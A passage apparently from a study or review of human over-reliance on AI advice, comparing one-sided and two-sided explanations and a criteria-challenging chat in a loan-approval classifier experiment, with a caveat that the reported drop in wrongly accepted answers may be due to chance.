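| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Two-sided explanations helped them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, as a remedy for over-reliance should. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7, so it could be due to chance.

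He and colleagues based the chat that challenges the user's criteria on the same idea, and found no significant improvement in trust or reliance over the ordinary rule-based chat. This may be partly because the chat compared the user's own reasons with the classifier's explanation. A user who had judged an applicant correctly, but by different criteria from the classifier's, would see the mismatch and might take it as a sign that she was wrong.

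A more even-handed chat would present the arguments for approving and for refusing the applicant before revealing the classifier's label. It would need evidence from outside the classifier, such as what happened to similar past applicants. None of the five groups in the loan study used such a chat.
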